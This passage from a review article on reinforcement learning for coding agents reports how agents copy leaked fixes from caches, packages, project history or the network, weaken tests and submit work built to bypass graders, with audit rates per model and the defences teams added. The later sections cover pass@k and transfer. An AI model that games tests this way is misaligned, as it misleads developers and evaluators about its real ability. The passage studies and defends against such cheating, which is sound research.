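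The two wide ranges from Du and colleagues may include legitimate work. Programmers read a project's history for honest reasons, such as finding out when a bug first appeared, and adding a test for a repaired bug is good practice. Their table lists both under "shortcut exploitation" without separating copying a fix from consulting the history, or weakening a test from adding one. The upper figures of about 20% are therefore best read as the share of attempts in which the agent could have taken each shortcut. The 1.9% for downloading the fix is easier to interpret, since that action has few innocent explanations in a repair task.

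Zhang and colleagues give the most informative figures because they report shortcuts among rewarded attempts as well as among all attempts. The figures come from one early run on tasks that ask the agent to build a whole feature in an existing project. The agent sometimes found the finished feature in leftover build folders, installed packages or caches, and copied it into place. From the two percentages, we can work out how much more often these attempts earned a reward than the others did:

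(0.4284 / 0.1233) / (0.5716 / 0.8767) ≈ 5.3

Attempts that used leaked code were about 5.3 times as likely to earn a reward. This ratio doesn't depend on the overall success rate, which cancels out of the calculation. Part of the difference could arise because the tasks with leaks happened to be easier, but having a copy of the finished feature is an obvious advantage.

Training reinforces a difference that large. Zhang and colleagues used groups of eight attempts and the same kind of advantage as DeepSWE. If one attempt copies a solution to a task that the agent can't yet solve, it therefore gets the only positive advantage in its group, and training makes the seven failed attempts that didn't copy less likely. Many of the feature tasks were this hard. When the team screened 3,104 of them with another model, that model failed all eight attempts on 83% of them.

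Xiaomi doesn't give a rate from before its clean-ups, but it illustrates five ways its agent looked for an existing solution: installing a newer release and reading its code, downloading a single corrected file, copying the whole current project, reading the discussion of the original bug, and checking which later versions existed. Each time, the agent stated its plan openly in its written reasoning, in one case writing that "the issue is likely fixed in later versions". Such remarks make shortcuts easy for an auditor to spot, but examples chosen for their clarity can't show how many shortcuts agents take without mentioning them.

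### Agreement between the teams

All four reports describe agents that found the solution in material left inside the environment or on the network. The way most teams create tasks is a more likely cause than one team's careless set-up, because Song and colleagues and Liu and colleagues had also blocked access to stored fixes in their own runs. Most teams take a public project back to an earlier state and give the agent a command line, but the later state still exists in many places. Even SWE-smith's artificial bugs have this weakness. Its makers created them by damaging working code, so the published project contains the answer.

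The four teams found copying in more than one family of models. Xiaomi trained its own model, while the other three teams trained versions of Qwen.

The four reports are not fully independent. Huawei researchers worked on both *LEGO-RL* and *MACO-RL*, and teams that have read about a leak know where to look for it in their own runs. The reports describe the same kinds of shortcut but different frequencies, which depend on how many leaks an environment contains and what each team counts. They also can't show how common shortcuts are in runs whose developers never checked for them.

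### SWE-Marathon and the shortcuts that earned nothing

In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) audited finished models on much longer tasks. The benchmark's 20 tasks include rebuilding an existing program in another language, making a working copy of a commercial web product, and speeding up machine-learning code. The team estimates that each task would take an expert 40 to 400 hours, and gives the agent two to ten hours. They ran 13 combinations of model and harness five times on every task, for 1,300 episodes. No combination succeeded in more than 30% of its attempts.

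A language model then helped review the full record of each episode and gave it a suspicion score from 0 to 1. A score of 0.3 marks the first action that looks like an exploit, such as probing the scoring program or opening a solution file. A score of 0.85 or more means the agent submitted work designed to bypass the tests.

By this measure, agents attempted a shortcut in about 179 episodes (13.8%). They submitted one in 132 episodes (10.2%), or roughly three-quarters of the episodes with an attempt. None of the 132 earned a reward.

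In 200 episodes each, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 submitted a shortcut 26.0% of the time, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 22.0%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 0.5% (one episode). GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro together account for 96 of the 132 cases. Attempts were most common on tasks that ask for a copy of existing software, where the original program is a ready-made answer.

The audit found no rewarded shortcuts partly because of how it works. It detects a shortcut if the agent left evidence in the episode's record or set off one of the scoring program's alarms. A shortcut that set off an alarm had, by definition, already failed, and the audit would count one that left no evidence and passed the tests as an honest success. Desai and colleagues therefore describe their rates as lower bounds and say they haven't measured how many shortcuts the audit misses. The 132 cases show that the defences work against shortcuts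 the team can recognise.

### Why these audits can't identify the cause

Reinforcement learning may contribute to conduct like this, since a reward for passing tests favours anything that passes them, but an audit of a finished model cannot separate its effect from those of other training. The model first learned from large amounts of text, including discussions of how to get round tests and look up answers. Its developer may then have trained it on examples, people's preferences, coding tasks and instructions about honest conduct. Any of these could have made shortcuts more or less common.

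GPT-5.5 submitted shortcuts about fifty times as often as Claude Opus 4.7, but the reason is unclear. The two models differ in their data, training methods and safeguards, and their developers don't disclose enough to show whether GPT-5.5 had more reinforcement learning, looser training tests or weaker training against cheating.

The harness can also affect how often the same model shows signs of cheating. In a closer study of 526 failed episodes from ten kinds of task, Desai and colleagues found signs of cheating in 24% of GPT-5.5's failures when it ran in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. In Terminus 2, a simple open harness, the share was 57%, or 24 of 42 failures. The team counted every failure with a sign of cheating, so these shares don't show that cheating caused the failures. The numbers are also small, but such a large difference between harnesses is a good reason not to attribute the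 behavior to training alone.

Counts taken during training are better evidence of whether training caused the behavior, but they don't establish it. The 12.33% from Zhang and colleagues is an average over one run. If the untrained Qwen model would have copied leaked code in 12% of attempts anyway, training had no effect on the rate, but if it would have done so in 2%, training multiplied the rate by six. To find out, a team would have to leave a known leak open and count how often the same model uses it at the start of training, at several later points, and in a control run that gives no reward for copied solutions. Finding out whether a habit of taking shortcuts spreads to unrelated behavior would require tests on other tasks.

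### What shortcuts do to scores, episode lengths and apparent skill

Zhang and colleagues saw agents copy existing code during training and also on SWE-bench Verified and FeatureBench, a public benchmark in which agents build whole features. Leaks can therefore inflate final test scores as well as training rewards. None of the reports measures the size of this effect on either benchmark, but it could be large. Suppose an agent can repair 60% of issues without copying, and copies a working fix in 5% of attempts, regardless of difficulty. Copying helps only on the 40% of issues it would otherwise fail, so it scores 62%. If training raises the copying rate to 20%, the score rises six points to 68%, even though the agent is no better at repairing issues.

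Many of the gains from reinforcement learning are about that size. In the three harnesses that Du and colleagues used, training raised scores on SWE-bench Verified by 5.8 to 9.4 points. They ran this training with their defences in place, so the gains are more credible than the same figures from an unprotected environment. The calculation may understate the problem, because an agent is probably more likely to look for an existing fix when it is stuck.

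Shortcuts can also distort episode length. If writing a repair takes 80 turns and copying one takes 20, an agent that copies in a fifth of its attempts will average 68 turns. Someone who sees only the average could conclude that training had made the agent more efficient. When the team closes the leak, the average returns to 80, which can look as if the agent had learned to persist. This makes Qwen3-Coder-Next's growth in turns hard to interpret, because the figure comes from a run with downloads blocked.

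Agents can also learn to take more turns when the environment stays the same and no leak is closed during training. In one harness, the average attempt grew from 46.6 turns to 83.1, even though the defences of *LEGO-RL* were in place throughout.

Copied solutions weaken the evidence for skill most directly. If 20% of the attempts in Zhang and colleagues' early run had earned a reward, attempts that used leaked code would account for 8.6 of those 20 percentage points, so the success rate could drop to 11.4% once the leak closed. The actual drop would depend on how many of these tasks the agent could have solved without the leaked code. In one of the team's examples, the agent copied the missing code from a parallel folder and fixed the resulting import errors, which took some programming even though it hadn't written the feature.

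A leak can affect which tasks the agent trains on. Du and colleagues kept tasks that a model had solved in one to three of four trial attempts, and He and colleagues chose most of theirs in a similar way. This filter normally selects tasks of useful difficulty, but if a team applies it before fixing a leak, it also selects hard tasks that the model solved only when it happened to find the answer. The training set then contains a larger share of leaky tasks than the original collection, and the model succeeds on those tasks only when it copies the answer.

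### How far cleaned environments solve the problem

Developers have responded by keeping existing fixes out of the agent's reach and stopping its edits to the tests from affecting the grade. Du and colleagues withhold the tests until grading and undo any changes the agent made to test files. They also reduce the project's history to a single entry while the agent works, and block its network access from a part of the system it doesn't control. He and colleagues hide the history, disable the commands that read it, and allow network connections only to approved services. Zhang and colleagues removed the leftover copies and protected the test files.

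Xiaomi deletes the commit history after the point where the task begins, so the agent can study how the code developed, as a programmer would, without seeing the fix. Hiding the whole history is safer, but the agent then gets no practice with a tool it will have in ordinary work.

After cleaning up its environments, Xiaomi set a separate agent to search them for ways to cheat, starting from known shortcuts. The agent found many that the clean-up had missed and that had not appeared in training. Xiaomi closed these and repeated the search, which kept turning up more, until the agent could no longer find a working exploit in any environment.

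During the final run, Xiaomi's grader also changed the reward of any confirmed case to 0. Suppose four of 16 attempts pass, one of them with a copied fix. Without the correction, all four get an advantage of +0.75. With it, the three honest successes get +0.81 and the copied one gets −0.19, the same as an ordinary failure, so training makes copying less likely. (These figures leave out Xiaomi's adjustment for quality.)

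The share of confirmed cases stayed below 2% for both models throughout that run, not counting any cases the grader missed. At about 25,000 attempts per step, 2% would be 500 attempts, so even a low rate leaves many cases for the grader to catch.

Earlier training may have contributed to the low rate of cheating in the final run, along with the cleaned environments and the penalty. Xiaomi had collected cases in which its model cheated, rewritten them so that the model notices the fault in its reasoning and returns to the task, and trained the model on the rewritten versions. It reports that this improved the model's conduct but gives no figures.

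None of the four training reports gives a rate of shortcuts both before and after its defences. Du and colleagues measured a rate of 20% before defences and Xiaomi measured 2% after them, but the two figures aren't comparable because they come from different models, tasks and definitions. The best controlled evidence that better grading helps comes from Liu and colleagues, whose agent scored higher on SWE-bench Verified when they trained it with stricter tests. They studied wrong patches that passed loose tests and didn't measure copying or tampering.

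Agents trained with these defences still improved, which gives the developers' answer some further support. With their two safeguards in place, He and colleagues' 9-billion-parameter agent improved from 41.8% to 56.4% on SWE-bench Verified, and Du and colleagues' agent improved in all three harnesses. Reinforcement learning can evidently raise scores without the known shortcuts, provided the agents faced the same restrictions in the final test.

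No amount of cleaning can remove a fix that the model memorised before reinforcement learning began, and OpenAI found such memorised fixes in leading models. Withholding tests doesn't prevent an agent from writing code that covers every case a test might check, as Xiaomi's agent did when the company trained it without the quality ranking. Du and colleagues say that their defences address the failures they observed but don't guarantee protection against others.

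## Whether training created the behaviours or made them more frequent

Coding agents still improved after developers blocked the known shortcuts, so reinforcement learning does seem to raise real skill. Training might give an agent new abilities, or it might make the agent do reliably what it could already do occasionally. If training only adds reliability, the starting model limits how good the agent can become, and developers who want a better agent need a better starting model.

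Most of the published gains could come from agents solving more reliably the tasks their starting models could already solve some of the time. Some trained agents solve more tasks in one attempt than their starting models solve in four, but four attempts are too few to show that a model can't solve a task.

### What repeated attempts can show

A model that solves a task in 5% of its attempts will succeed at least once in 16 tries about 56% of the time. If training raises its single-attempt success rate to 60%, the model becomes far more useful but may not have gained a new ability.

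Pass@k makes this comparison possible. A tester runs n attempts at a task, counts the c successes, and calculates the chance that k attempts drawn from the n include at least one success:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. With three successes in 64 attempts, the estimated chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds (pass@16) is 58%. If training only made the model succeed more often on tasks it could already solve, the trained model should lead at k = 1 and the untrained model should catch up as k grows. If training created new abilities, the trained model should keep some of its lead even at large k.

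Models often have plenty of room to become more reliable at tasks they already solve in some attempts. *Kimi-Dev* (2025) describes a coding model that solved 48.6% of SWE-bench Verified in one attempt and 74.0% in ten, without reinforcement learning on multi-turn episodes. Such training could add about 25 points to the single-attempt score without solving any issue the model hadn't already solved within ten attempts.

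Repeated failure is harder to interpret. The table gives the highest success rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, when every attempt fails.

| Failed attempts | Highest plausible success rate |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 16 | 17% |
| 64 | 4.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

### From single answers to long episodes

The dispute began with models that write one answer to a maths or coding problem. Yue and colleagues (2025) argued that reinforcement learning doesn't extend what the starting model can do. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, summarise the maths evidence as showing that the trained model does better on single attempts, but the two models' pass@k curves converge as k grows. On this view, training makes the model more likely to produce solutions that the starting model could already find.

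GRPO gives some reason to expect that training made existing behaviours more frequent, because it can't reinforce a solution that appears in none of the attempts. The choice of tasks adds to the effect. Before training, *SWE-Universe* (2026) removed tasks that were too hard or too easy for the starting model. Du and colleagues filtered their tasks in a similar way, as did He and colleagues, so all these agents practised mainly on tasks that a model could already solve sometimes.

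Long episodes complicate the argument because improvements on individual steps multiply. Suppose a repair takes five steps and the untrained model gets each one right 20% of the time, so it completes the repair in about one attempt in 3,000. If practice on easier tasks raises the success rate to 80% per step, the agent completes the repair 33% of the time. There is a 98% chance that 64 attempts by the untrained model would all fail, so the repair would look like a new ability on a pass@64 test. It is a new ability for someone using the agent, even though the untrained model could already do each step.

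Zhai and colleagues define a model's capability boundary as the set of problems it could solve at least once with unlimited attempts. But a language model gives some tiny probability to almost any text, so with unlimited attempts it could solve nearly everything. In practice, a new ability therefore has to mean one that was too rare to find in a stated number of attempts before training.

### A search agent with 64 attempts per question

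Zhai and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions with a search tool. They trained one to imitate expert solutions to 200 questions and the other with GRPO on the same questions, rewarding only a correct final answer. Each model then made 64 attempts at 300 test problems of three kinds. Comparison questions require two separate searches. In bridge questions, one search depends on the result of another, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. The third kind, maths problems with no searching allowed, served as a control.

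| Problems solved at least once, out of 100 | Untrained | Imitation | Reinforcement learning | Gained over untrained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 84 | 89 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Comparison questions | 82 | 85 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Bridge questions | 77 | 73 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

The team concludes that reinforcement learning extended what the agent could do on bridge questions. With a single attempt, the trained agent scored slightly lower than the untrained one, 33.5% against 36.3%. It moved ahead after about four attempts, and its lead kept growing as the number increased, the opposite of the pattern in maths.

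Five questions gained and one lost is weak evidence for that conclusion, since chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 22% of the time. Pooling the two kinds of search question gives ten gained and two lost, which chance would produce about 4% of the time. The maths control shows how much noise to expect, because six problems there were solved by only one of the two models, with no overall gain. If the untrained model has a 1% chance of answering a question correctly on each attempt, it will still fail all 64 attempts 53% of the time. Unlike the successful coding and web runs, this run also didn't improve the success rate on single attempts.

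The contrast with imitation is clearer. The reinforcement-learning agent solved nine bridge questions that the imitation agent never solved, and the imitation agent solved one that the reinforcement-learning agent never solved. In 64 attempts at a bridge question, the imitation agent used an average of 14.7 different search sequences, compared with 40.1 for the untrained model and 45.5 after reinforcement learning. Copying a narrow set of solutions seems to have reduced the variety that later training could draw on. Wei and colleagues suspected the same of WebAgent-R1's long-reasoning warm start, and this loss of variety might help explain why reinforcement learning failed to improve Together AI's imitation-trained models.

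Zhai and colleagues think training shifted the agent towards those of its existing strategies that more often led to a correct answer, which would mean it made behaviours more frequent rather than creating them. Their tests gave mixed evidence on whether the agent's searching or its reasoning improved. The untrained model predicted the trained agent's reasoning less well than its search queries, which suggests a change in how the agent uses what it finds. But free-form reasoning is usually less predictable than a short query anyway. When the team combined one model's searches with the other's reasoning, the trained model's reasoning raised accuracy by less than 2 points, within the noise of about 4, and the results slightly favoured better searching as the explanation.

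### One attempt after training against several before

Other studies made fewer attempts per task but reported larger gains. *Explore More, Drift Less* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-14B on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent writes Python code to operate simulated everyday applications. It used no warm start and rewarded only complete success. The study also trained Qwen3.5-9B to repair software. *SPROUT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3.8-27B on software tasks with a method that resumes failed attempts partway through.

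The table compares these results with those of Golubev and colleagues. "Several attempts" means ten for their agent, tested after its warm start, and four for the others. DeepSWE here refers to the benchmark that Xiaomi used, not Together AI's agent.

| Study | Test | Before, one attempt | Before, several attempts | After, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pu and colleagues | AppWorld, standard set | 32.4% | 58.9% | 83.2% |
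| Pu and colleagues | AppWorld, harder set | 19.7% | 37.7% | 66.1% |
| Pu and colleagues | SWE-bench Verified | 31.3% | 43.8% | 47.9% |
| Golubev and colleagues | SWE-bench Verified | 20.5% | 43.0% | 39.0% |
| SPROUT team | SWE-bench Pro v2 Hard | 62.7% | 88.2% | 84.3% |
| SPROUT team | DeepSWE | 37.2% | 71.7% | 40.7% |
| SPROUT team | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 49.4% | 66.3% | 64.0% |

In the last four rows, the trained agent solves fewer tasks in one attempt than its starting model solved in several. Greater reliability could explain all of these gains. On DeepSWE, allowing four attempts raised the starting model's score by 34.5 points, while training raised the single-attempt score by only 3.5.

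Pu and colleagues' agents did better in one attempt than their starting models did in four. They conclude that reinforcement learning added capability that repeated sampling can't reach. Four attempts are too few to establish that, since a model that solves a task 20% of the time will fail four times in a row 41% of the time. The AppWorld gaps of 24 and 28 points are still the strongest sign of new ability in any of these runs. If training only made the agents more reliable, the starting model must already have been able to solve at least another quarter of the tasks, but too rarely for four attempts to reveal it.

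The training record gives some support to that possibility. The model attempted each of the 90 training tasks 32 times per step, and within about ten steps at least one attempt at every task succeeded. The model could therefore solve nearly every training task at least sometimes early on, though by then it had already begun to learn.

Much of what Pu and colleagues' software agent gained was probably the ability to work within a particular harness and budget, rather than to repair bugs it could not fix before. They limited each attempt to 80 turns and 36,000 tokens, and Qwen3.5-9B scored 31.3% before training. The same untrained model scored 56.2% in the *Arctic-SWE* runs, which used a different harness and 483 of the 500 issues. That is higher than both its four-attempt score and its trained score under Pu and colleagues' limits.

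*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (2025) reports that training with tools raises pass@k as well as the average score. Unless k is large, the rise in pass@k, like the rise Cursor reported for Composer 2, could come entirely from the model succeeding more often on problems it could already sometimes solve.

### Handing a half-finished task to another model

To find where in an episode the gain from reinforcement learning arises, Liu and Qian (2026), in *Reach or Solve?*, had one model begin a task and another finish it. In each pair, one model was trained by imitation and the other by imitation followed by reinforcement learning. One pair worked on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. The other pairs planned trips on the TravelPlanner benchmark. Their models came from *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (Wu, Sun and colleagues,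 2026).

| Model that starts | Model that finishes | ALFWorld, new rooms | TravelPlanner, 1.5 billion parameters | TravelPlanner, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Imitation | 5.8% | 6.1% | 20.0% |
| Imitation | Reinforcement learning | 12.5% | 14.4% | 29.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | Imitation | 48.3% | 7.8% | 38.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning | 79.2% | 33.9% | 58.9% |

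On ALFWorld, the imitation model took over from the reinforcement-learning model when the task was exactly two actions from completion. This raised the imitation model's success rate from 5.8% to 48.3%, so it could often finish a task that was nearly done. On its own, it got that close in only 13.3% of episodes, compared with 82.5% for the reinforcement-learning model. In almost all of the episodes where it didn't get that close, it was stuck repeating actions that changed nothing.

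Reinforcement learning also made the agent better at finishing tasks. When both models started from identical copies of 115 such positions, the imitation model completed 56.5% of the tasks and the reinforcement-learning model completed 95.7%. In one example, the agent was already holding the pencil it had to put on a shelf. The imitation model spent its first action looking around, while the reinforcement-learning model walked to a shelf and put the pencil down.

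Small improvements seem to multiply here, as in the five-step repair. An agent that avoids loops and wastes fewer actions finishes far more often, even if every action it takes was already within its ability. The TravelPlanner results suggest that model size matters, because a good start barely helped the smallest imitation model but nearly doubled the success rate of the largest. The experiment can't show which abilities were new, because each model had only one try at finishing from each position, and Liu and Qian didn't test the models as they were before imitation training.

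### Is a reward for success enough?

Pu and colleagues found little benefit on AppWorld from more informative rewards, which might help an agent learn new behaviours if outcome reward can only reinforce existing ones. Giving partial credit for each test passed lowered the score by 1.8 points, or about three tasks. Cutting the group from 32 attempts to eight lowered it by 16.4 points.

They attribute this to large groups of attempts being more likely to include rare successes. If the agent solves a task 5% of the time, 34% of groups of eight attempts contain both a success and a failure, compared with 81% of groups of 32. They argue that other teams needed partial credit because those teams made too few attempts. But the run with groups of eight also had a quarter as many attempts in total, and the ablations didn't test partial credit with small groups, where it should help most.

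Wu and colleagues reached a different conclusion on TravelPlanner, where a plan must satisfy every commonsense rule and every user request. They compared a reward for complete success with three others: one that also counted each satisfied rule, one that counted only whole categories of rules, and one that moved from detailed to success-only scoring during training.

| Model size | Untrained | After imitation | Success-only reward | Best other reward |
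|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.0% | 6.9% | 33.8% | 34.9% (staged) |
| 3 billion | 0.0% | 12.2% | 46.6% | 49.9% (staged) |
| 7 billion | 0.1% | 19.7% | 60.9% | 62.8% (detailed) |

Rewarding success alone produced more than 90% of the best gain over imitation at every model size. The team calls success-only rewards suboptimal because models trained with some other reward scored higher at each size. With 1,000 test tasks, however, each score has a sampling error of about 1.5 points, so only the middle model's 3.3-point difference is much larger than noise.

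The untrained scores matter more for judging whether training created the behaviour. At a success rate of 0.1%, fewer than one in a hundred groups of eight attempts would contain a success, so outcome reward would have had almost nothing to reinforce. The first successes came from imitating 1,198 plans by a much larger model, and reinforcement learning then made successes three to five times as common. WebAgent-R1's small model had a similar problem and didn't improve without a warm start.

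### Credit for finding the file and fixing a test

In software repair, more detailed rewards made a clearer difference. Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-MILE*, reward an agent for milestones during an episode as well as for the final result. The agent gets credit when it first opens a file that needs attention. After each change to the code, a second copy of the project runs the hidden tests, and the agent gains or loses credit according to

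progress = p − 0.1 (if any test broke) − 0.5 × b

Here p is the share of failing tests the agent has fixed, and b is the share of working tests it has broken. The reward for an action is the change in progress, multiplied by 0.2. An edit that fixes one of two failing tests and breaks nothing earns 0.1. Breaking a test and then repairing it earns nothing overall. A fraction of each reward also goes to the steps that led up to it.

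| Training | SWE-bench Verified | Turns | SWE-bench Pro | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.6% | 79.6 | 30.8% | 85.8 |
| Standard GRPO | 58.2% | 113.5 | 33.9% | 111.6 |
| SWE-MILE without milestones | 59.4% | 115.5 | 34.7% | 115.6 |
| SWE-MILE | 63.8% | 81.8 | 39.3% | 78.4 |

The version without milestones kept the outcome reward and a penalty for malformed output. It produced 5.8 of the 10.2 points gained on SWE-bench Verified and 3.9 of the 8.5 on SWE-bench Pro, so the outcome reward accounts for roughly half of the improvement.

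In both runs without milestones, the average attempt grew by about 26 to 36 turns, in line with Xiaomi's and Qwen's findings. With milestones, the agent scored higher while taking about as many turns as the untrained model. Longer attempts therefore seem to be a by-product of rewarding only the result, and don't seem necessary for better repair. However, the milestones use information that the agent wouldn't otherwise receive, since the list of relevant files can come from the official fix.

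### What SPROUT adds to the outcome

SPROUT addresses the groups in which every attempt fails. It saves the agent's files and conversation after every turn, so a new attempt can start from any point in an old one. For each training task, the agent makes two fresh attempts and then three continuations of each, for eight in all. If both fresh attempts fail, the same model reads the test results under a different prompt, chooses where to resume, and writes the next action. Continuations that succeed get an advantage of +1, and those that fail get 0. The agent learns from the successful text without seeing the test results that guided it.

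The agent trained with SPROUT beat the one trained with standard GRPO by 9.8, 7.1 and 24.7 points on the three benchmarks, an average of 13.9. Part of that lead is due to GRPO lowering the untrained model's score on two of the three, including a fall from 49.4% to 39.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. On average, GRPO left the score about where it started, while SPROUT raised it by 13.2 points. The benchmarks are small, and SPROUT's 3.5-point gain on DeepSWE amounts to four tasks.

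Much of SPROUT's benefit may come from the test results rather than from resuming. The team checked this with GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, without training it. The model solved 85.8% of DeepSWE with the full method, 53.1% when the reviewing prompt showed only that an attempt had failed, and 49.6% when attempts resumed without a suggested action. With four fresh attempts it solved 68.1%, so resuming without good guidance was worse than starting again. If training works the same way, SPROUT's success is weak evidence about the effect of outcome reward alone. A training run with unguided continuations would test this.

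### Measurements that would separate the explanations

A convincing test would run the starting model and the trained agent with the same harness and limits, and report results for each task. Testers could first find tasks that the trained agent solves at least half the time and the starting model never solves in 64 attempts. They could then give the starting model 1,000 attempts at each of those few tasks. If it succeeded in 1% of attempts, training had made a rare solution common. If every attempt failed, the starting model's success rate was probably below 0.3%, and it would be reasonable to call the trained agent's success a new ability.

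Testers would also need to read the starting model's rare successes, which can make it look more capable than it is. Many comparison questions have only two possible answers, so 64 guesses are likely to include the right one. Guessing rarely fixes a bug, but the model can still pass because the tests are loose or because it copied a fix.

For habits such as checking edge cases, counting how often the model does it before and after training is enough to show whether training created the habit or made it more frequent. *OpenWebRL* made a similar comparison for its web agent, which was already diagnosing blocks when reinforcement learning began, so reinforcement learning did not create that habit. Researchers could also ask the starting model to check edge cases. If it does this well, it already had the ability.

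Of these studies, Zhai and colleagues' comes closest to reporting enough to tell whether training created the behaviours or made them more frequent. It tests the untrained, imitation-trained and reinforcement-learning models with 64 attempts each, but on short searches through ten paragraphs rather than on coding or websites. Golubev and colleagues give pass@10 at each stage of training, and Pu and colleagues give four-attempt scores before and after training. Cui and colleagues ran each issue four times but report averages, so they could calculate pass@4 from those runs. Together AI reports pass@16 for the trained DeepSWE agent, but the same figure for Qwen3-32B is needed for comparison.

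The missing measurements would take little compute compared with training. Running the starting model 64 times on each of AppWorld's 168 standard test tasks would take 10,752 attempts, fewer than Pu and colleagues used in four of their 90 training steps.

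## Tests on tasks outside the training set

Most of the gains described so far were measured on tests that closely resemble the training tasks. For example, agents trained on Python bug fixes are usually tested on other Python bug fixes. The studies below test agents under conditions less like their training. In these studies, gains from reinforcement learning carried over to new and larger coding tasks, less reliably to a different harness, and only weakly to unrelated kinds of agent tasks. Bad habits can also spread, as in one study where leading commercial models copied a way of cheating from code written by a smaller model.

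### Five distances from training

The table lists five changes from training, roughly from the smallest to the largest.

| What changes | What the agent can still rely on |
|---|---|
| Repository | The same language, commands and kind of task |
| Programming language | The same commands and kind of task |
| Harness | Its knowledge of code, but not the commands it practised |
| Kind of agent task | General habits, such as checking the result of an action |
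| General reasoning, with no tools | Careful reading and well-formatted answers |

An agent that improves on tasks slightly different from its training tasks may not improve on tasks that differ more, because each added difference can remove something the gain depended on. Suppose training raises an agent's score by ten points, six because it writes fewer malformed commands and four because it finds bugs better. It may keep all ten points in a new repository, only four in a harness with a different command format, and none in a web browser.

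### New repositories and larger coding tasks

DeepSWE and the agent from Golubev and colleagues both improved on repair tasks they had not trained on. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) tested one trained model on six outside benchmarks. They work at Surge AI, which built the training tasks, so they have an interest in showing that the tasks work well.

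The training run started from Kimi K2.7 Code, Moonshot AI's open model with a trillion parameters. The model trained on 1,000 repository tasks and 700 command-line tasks, with no warm start. The reward was the share of requested checks that an attempt passed, or zero if the attempt broke any existing behaviour covered by the tests. An attempt that passed 3 of 12 checks and broke nothing scored 0.25, while one that passed all 12 but broke one old test scored zero.

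| Benchmark | Main difference from training | Tasks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Same kind of task | 731 | 60.1% | 64.8% |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | Larger features | 113 | 31.0% | 43.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | New harness | 89 | 67.4% | 82.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | Harder command-line tasks, open internet | 74 | 1.4% | 12.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | Revised version of Terminal-Bench 3 | 66 | 0.0% | 7.6% |
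| SWE-Marathon | Builds lasting hours, new harness | 20 | 5.0% | 25.0% |

The model improved on all six benchmarks, and chance is unlikely to explain the overall pattern (p < 0.001 for the pooled results). Individual results are much less certain because the team ran the trained model only once on each benchmark. On SWE-Marathon, the 20-point gain means the model solved five tasks instead of one. On DeepSWE v1.1, the table uses the public leaderboard's score of 31.0% for the starting model. The team's own run of that model in the same harness scored 26.5%, so two tests of the same unchanged model can differ by 4.5 points.

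The evidence for transfer is that the model handled larger and harder tasks than it had trained on. Mehta and colleagues checked that no training task overlapped with a benchmark task, and they collected the training tasks before four of the six benchmarks came out. The three Terminal-Bench results don't show that training on repairs helps with command-line work, because 700 of the training tasks were command-line tasks.

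The team argues that the model learned to finish its work. The starting model's median failed attempt at a DeepSWE task still passed 86% of the target tests. The team then compared the two models' attempts at tasks that only the trained model had solved. The starting model forgot requirements, wrote tests that covered only what its own code already handled, broke existing features, or relied on an unchecked assumption. The trained model avoided these mistakes, but it was bound to look more careful because of how the tasks were chosen. A random sample of tasks, including some that only the starting model solved, would give a fairer picture.

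The trained model also took fewer steps, with the median falling from 150 to 98 on DeepSWE and from 102 to 78 on Terminal-Bench 3. In most of the coding runs described earlier, attempts grew longer. The partial credit may explain the difference, since *SWE-MILE* also rewarded progress within a task and kept attempts at about the untrained model's length.

### Three classes of software task

Training on one class of software task could help or hurt performance on another. Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *One to More, More to One*, divided tasks into three classes by the kind of software: services, data and security; user-facing applications; and systems and tools. They trained Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, in several ways and tested it on 618 SWE-bench Pro tasks, after removing 113 that earlier audits had found faulty.

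| Training | Services, data, security | User-facing applications | Systems and tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.7% | 54.4% | 51.9% |
| That class only | 53.5% | 55.1% | 52.6% |
| Equal numbers from each class | 54.5% | 57.1% | 54.6% |
| All tasks together | 54.8% | 56.7% | 55.1% |

Models trained on a mixture of classes scored higher in every class than models trained on that class alone. The run on all tasks had much more data, with 6,723 tasks against 516 to 1,652 for the single-class runs. The run with equal numbers of tasks from each class is more informative. It used the same 516 user-facing tasks as the single-class run, plus 1,032 tasks from the other two classes, and scored 2.0 points higher on user-facing software. It also scored 2.0 points higher on systems and tools, with fewer than a third as many tasks from that class as the single-class run. Each of these gaps is only about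 four tasks, and each score comes from one training run, but mixed training did better in all three classes, so practice on one class of software seems to have helped with the others.

Zhao and colleagues emphasise that during training on all tasks, one class of tasks sometimes improved while another got worse, a pattern they call a category see-saw. Averaged over 50 checkpoints, the overall gain was 1.13 points, but the gain in the weakest class at each checkpoint was only 0.08 points. Balancing the classes did not close this gap.

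Much of the gap could be noise, because each checkpoint was tested only twice. Judging by how much scores varied between rounds, three classes with equal true gains would still show a gap of about 0.8 points between the average and the lowest, compared with the reported 1.05. All three classes had improved in the final models.

The team then trained the three single-class models, or experts, further. Each expert learned from its own earlier successes, practised on a refreshed set of tasks, and learned from its successes again. The experts then scored 59.6%, 58.9% and 57.5% on their own classes. Finally, the team trained a single model to match the relevant expert's probabilities on each task, and it scored 58.1%, 59.4% and 56.6% on the same classes. One model can therefore perform nearly as well as the three experts. The stage-by-stage results include scores for each expert only on its own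 class, so they don't show whether specialising made it worse at the others.

### Other programming languages

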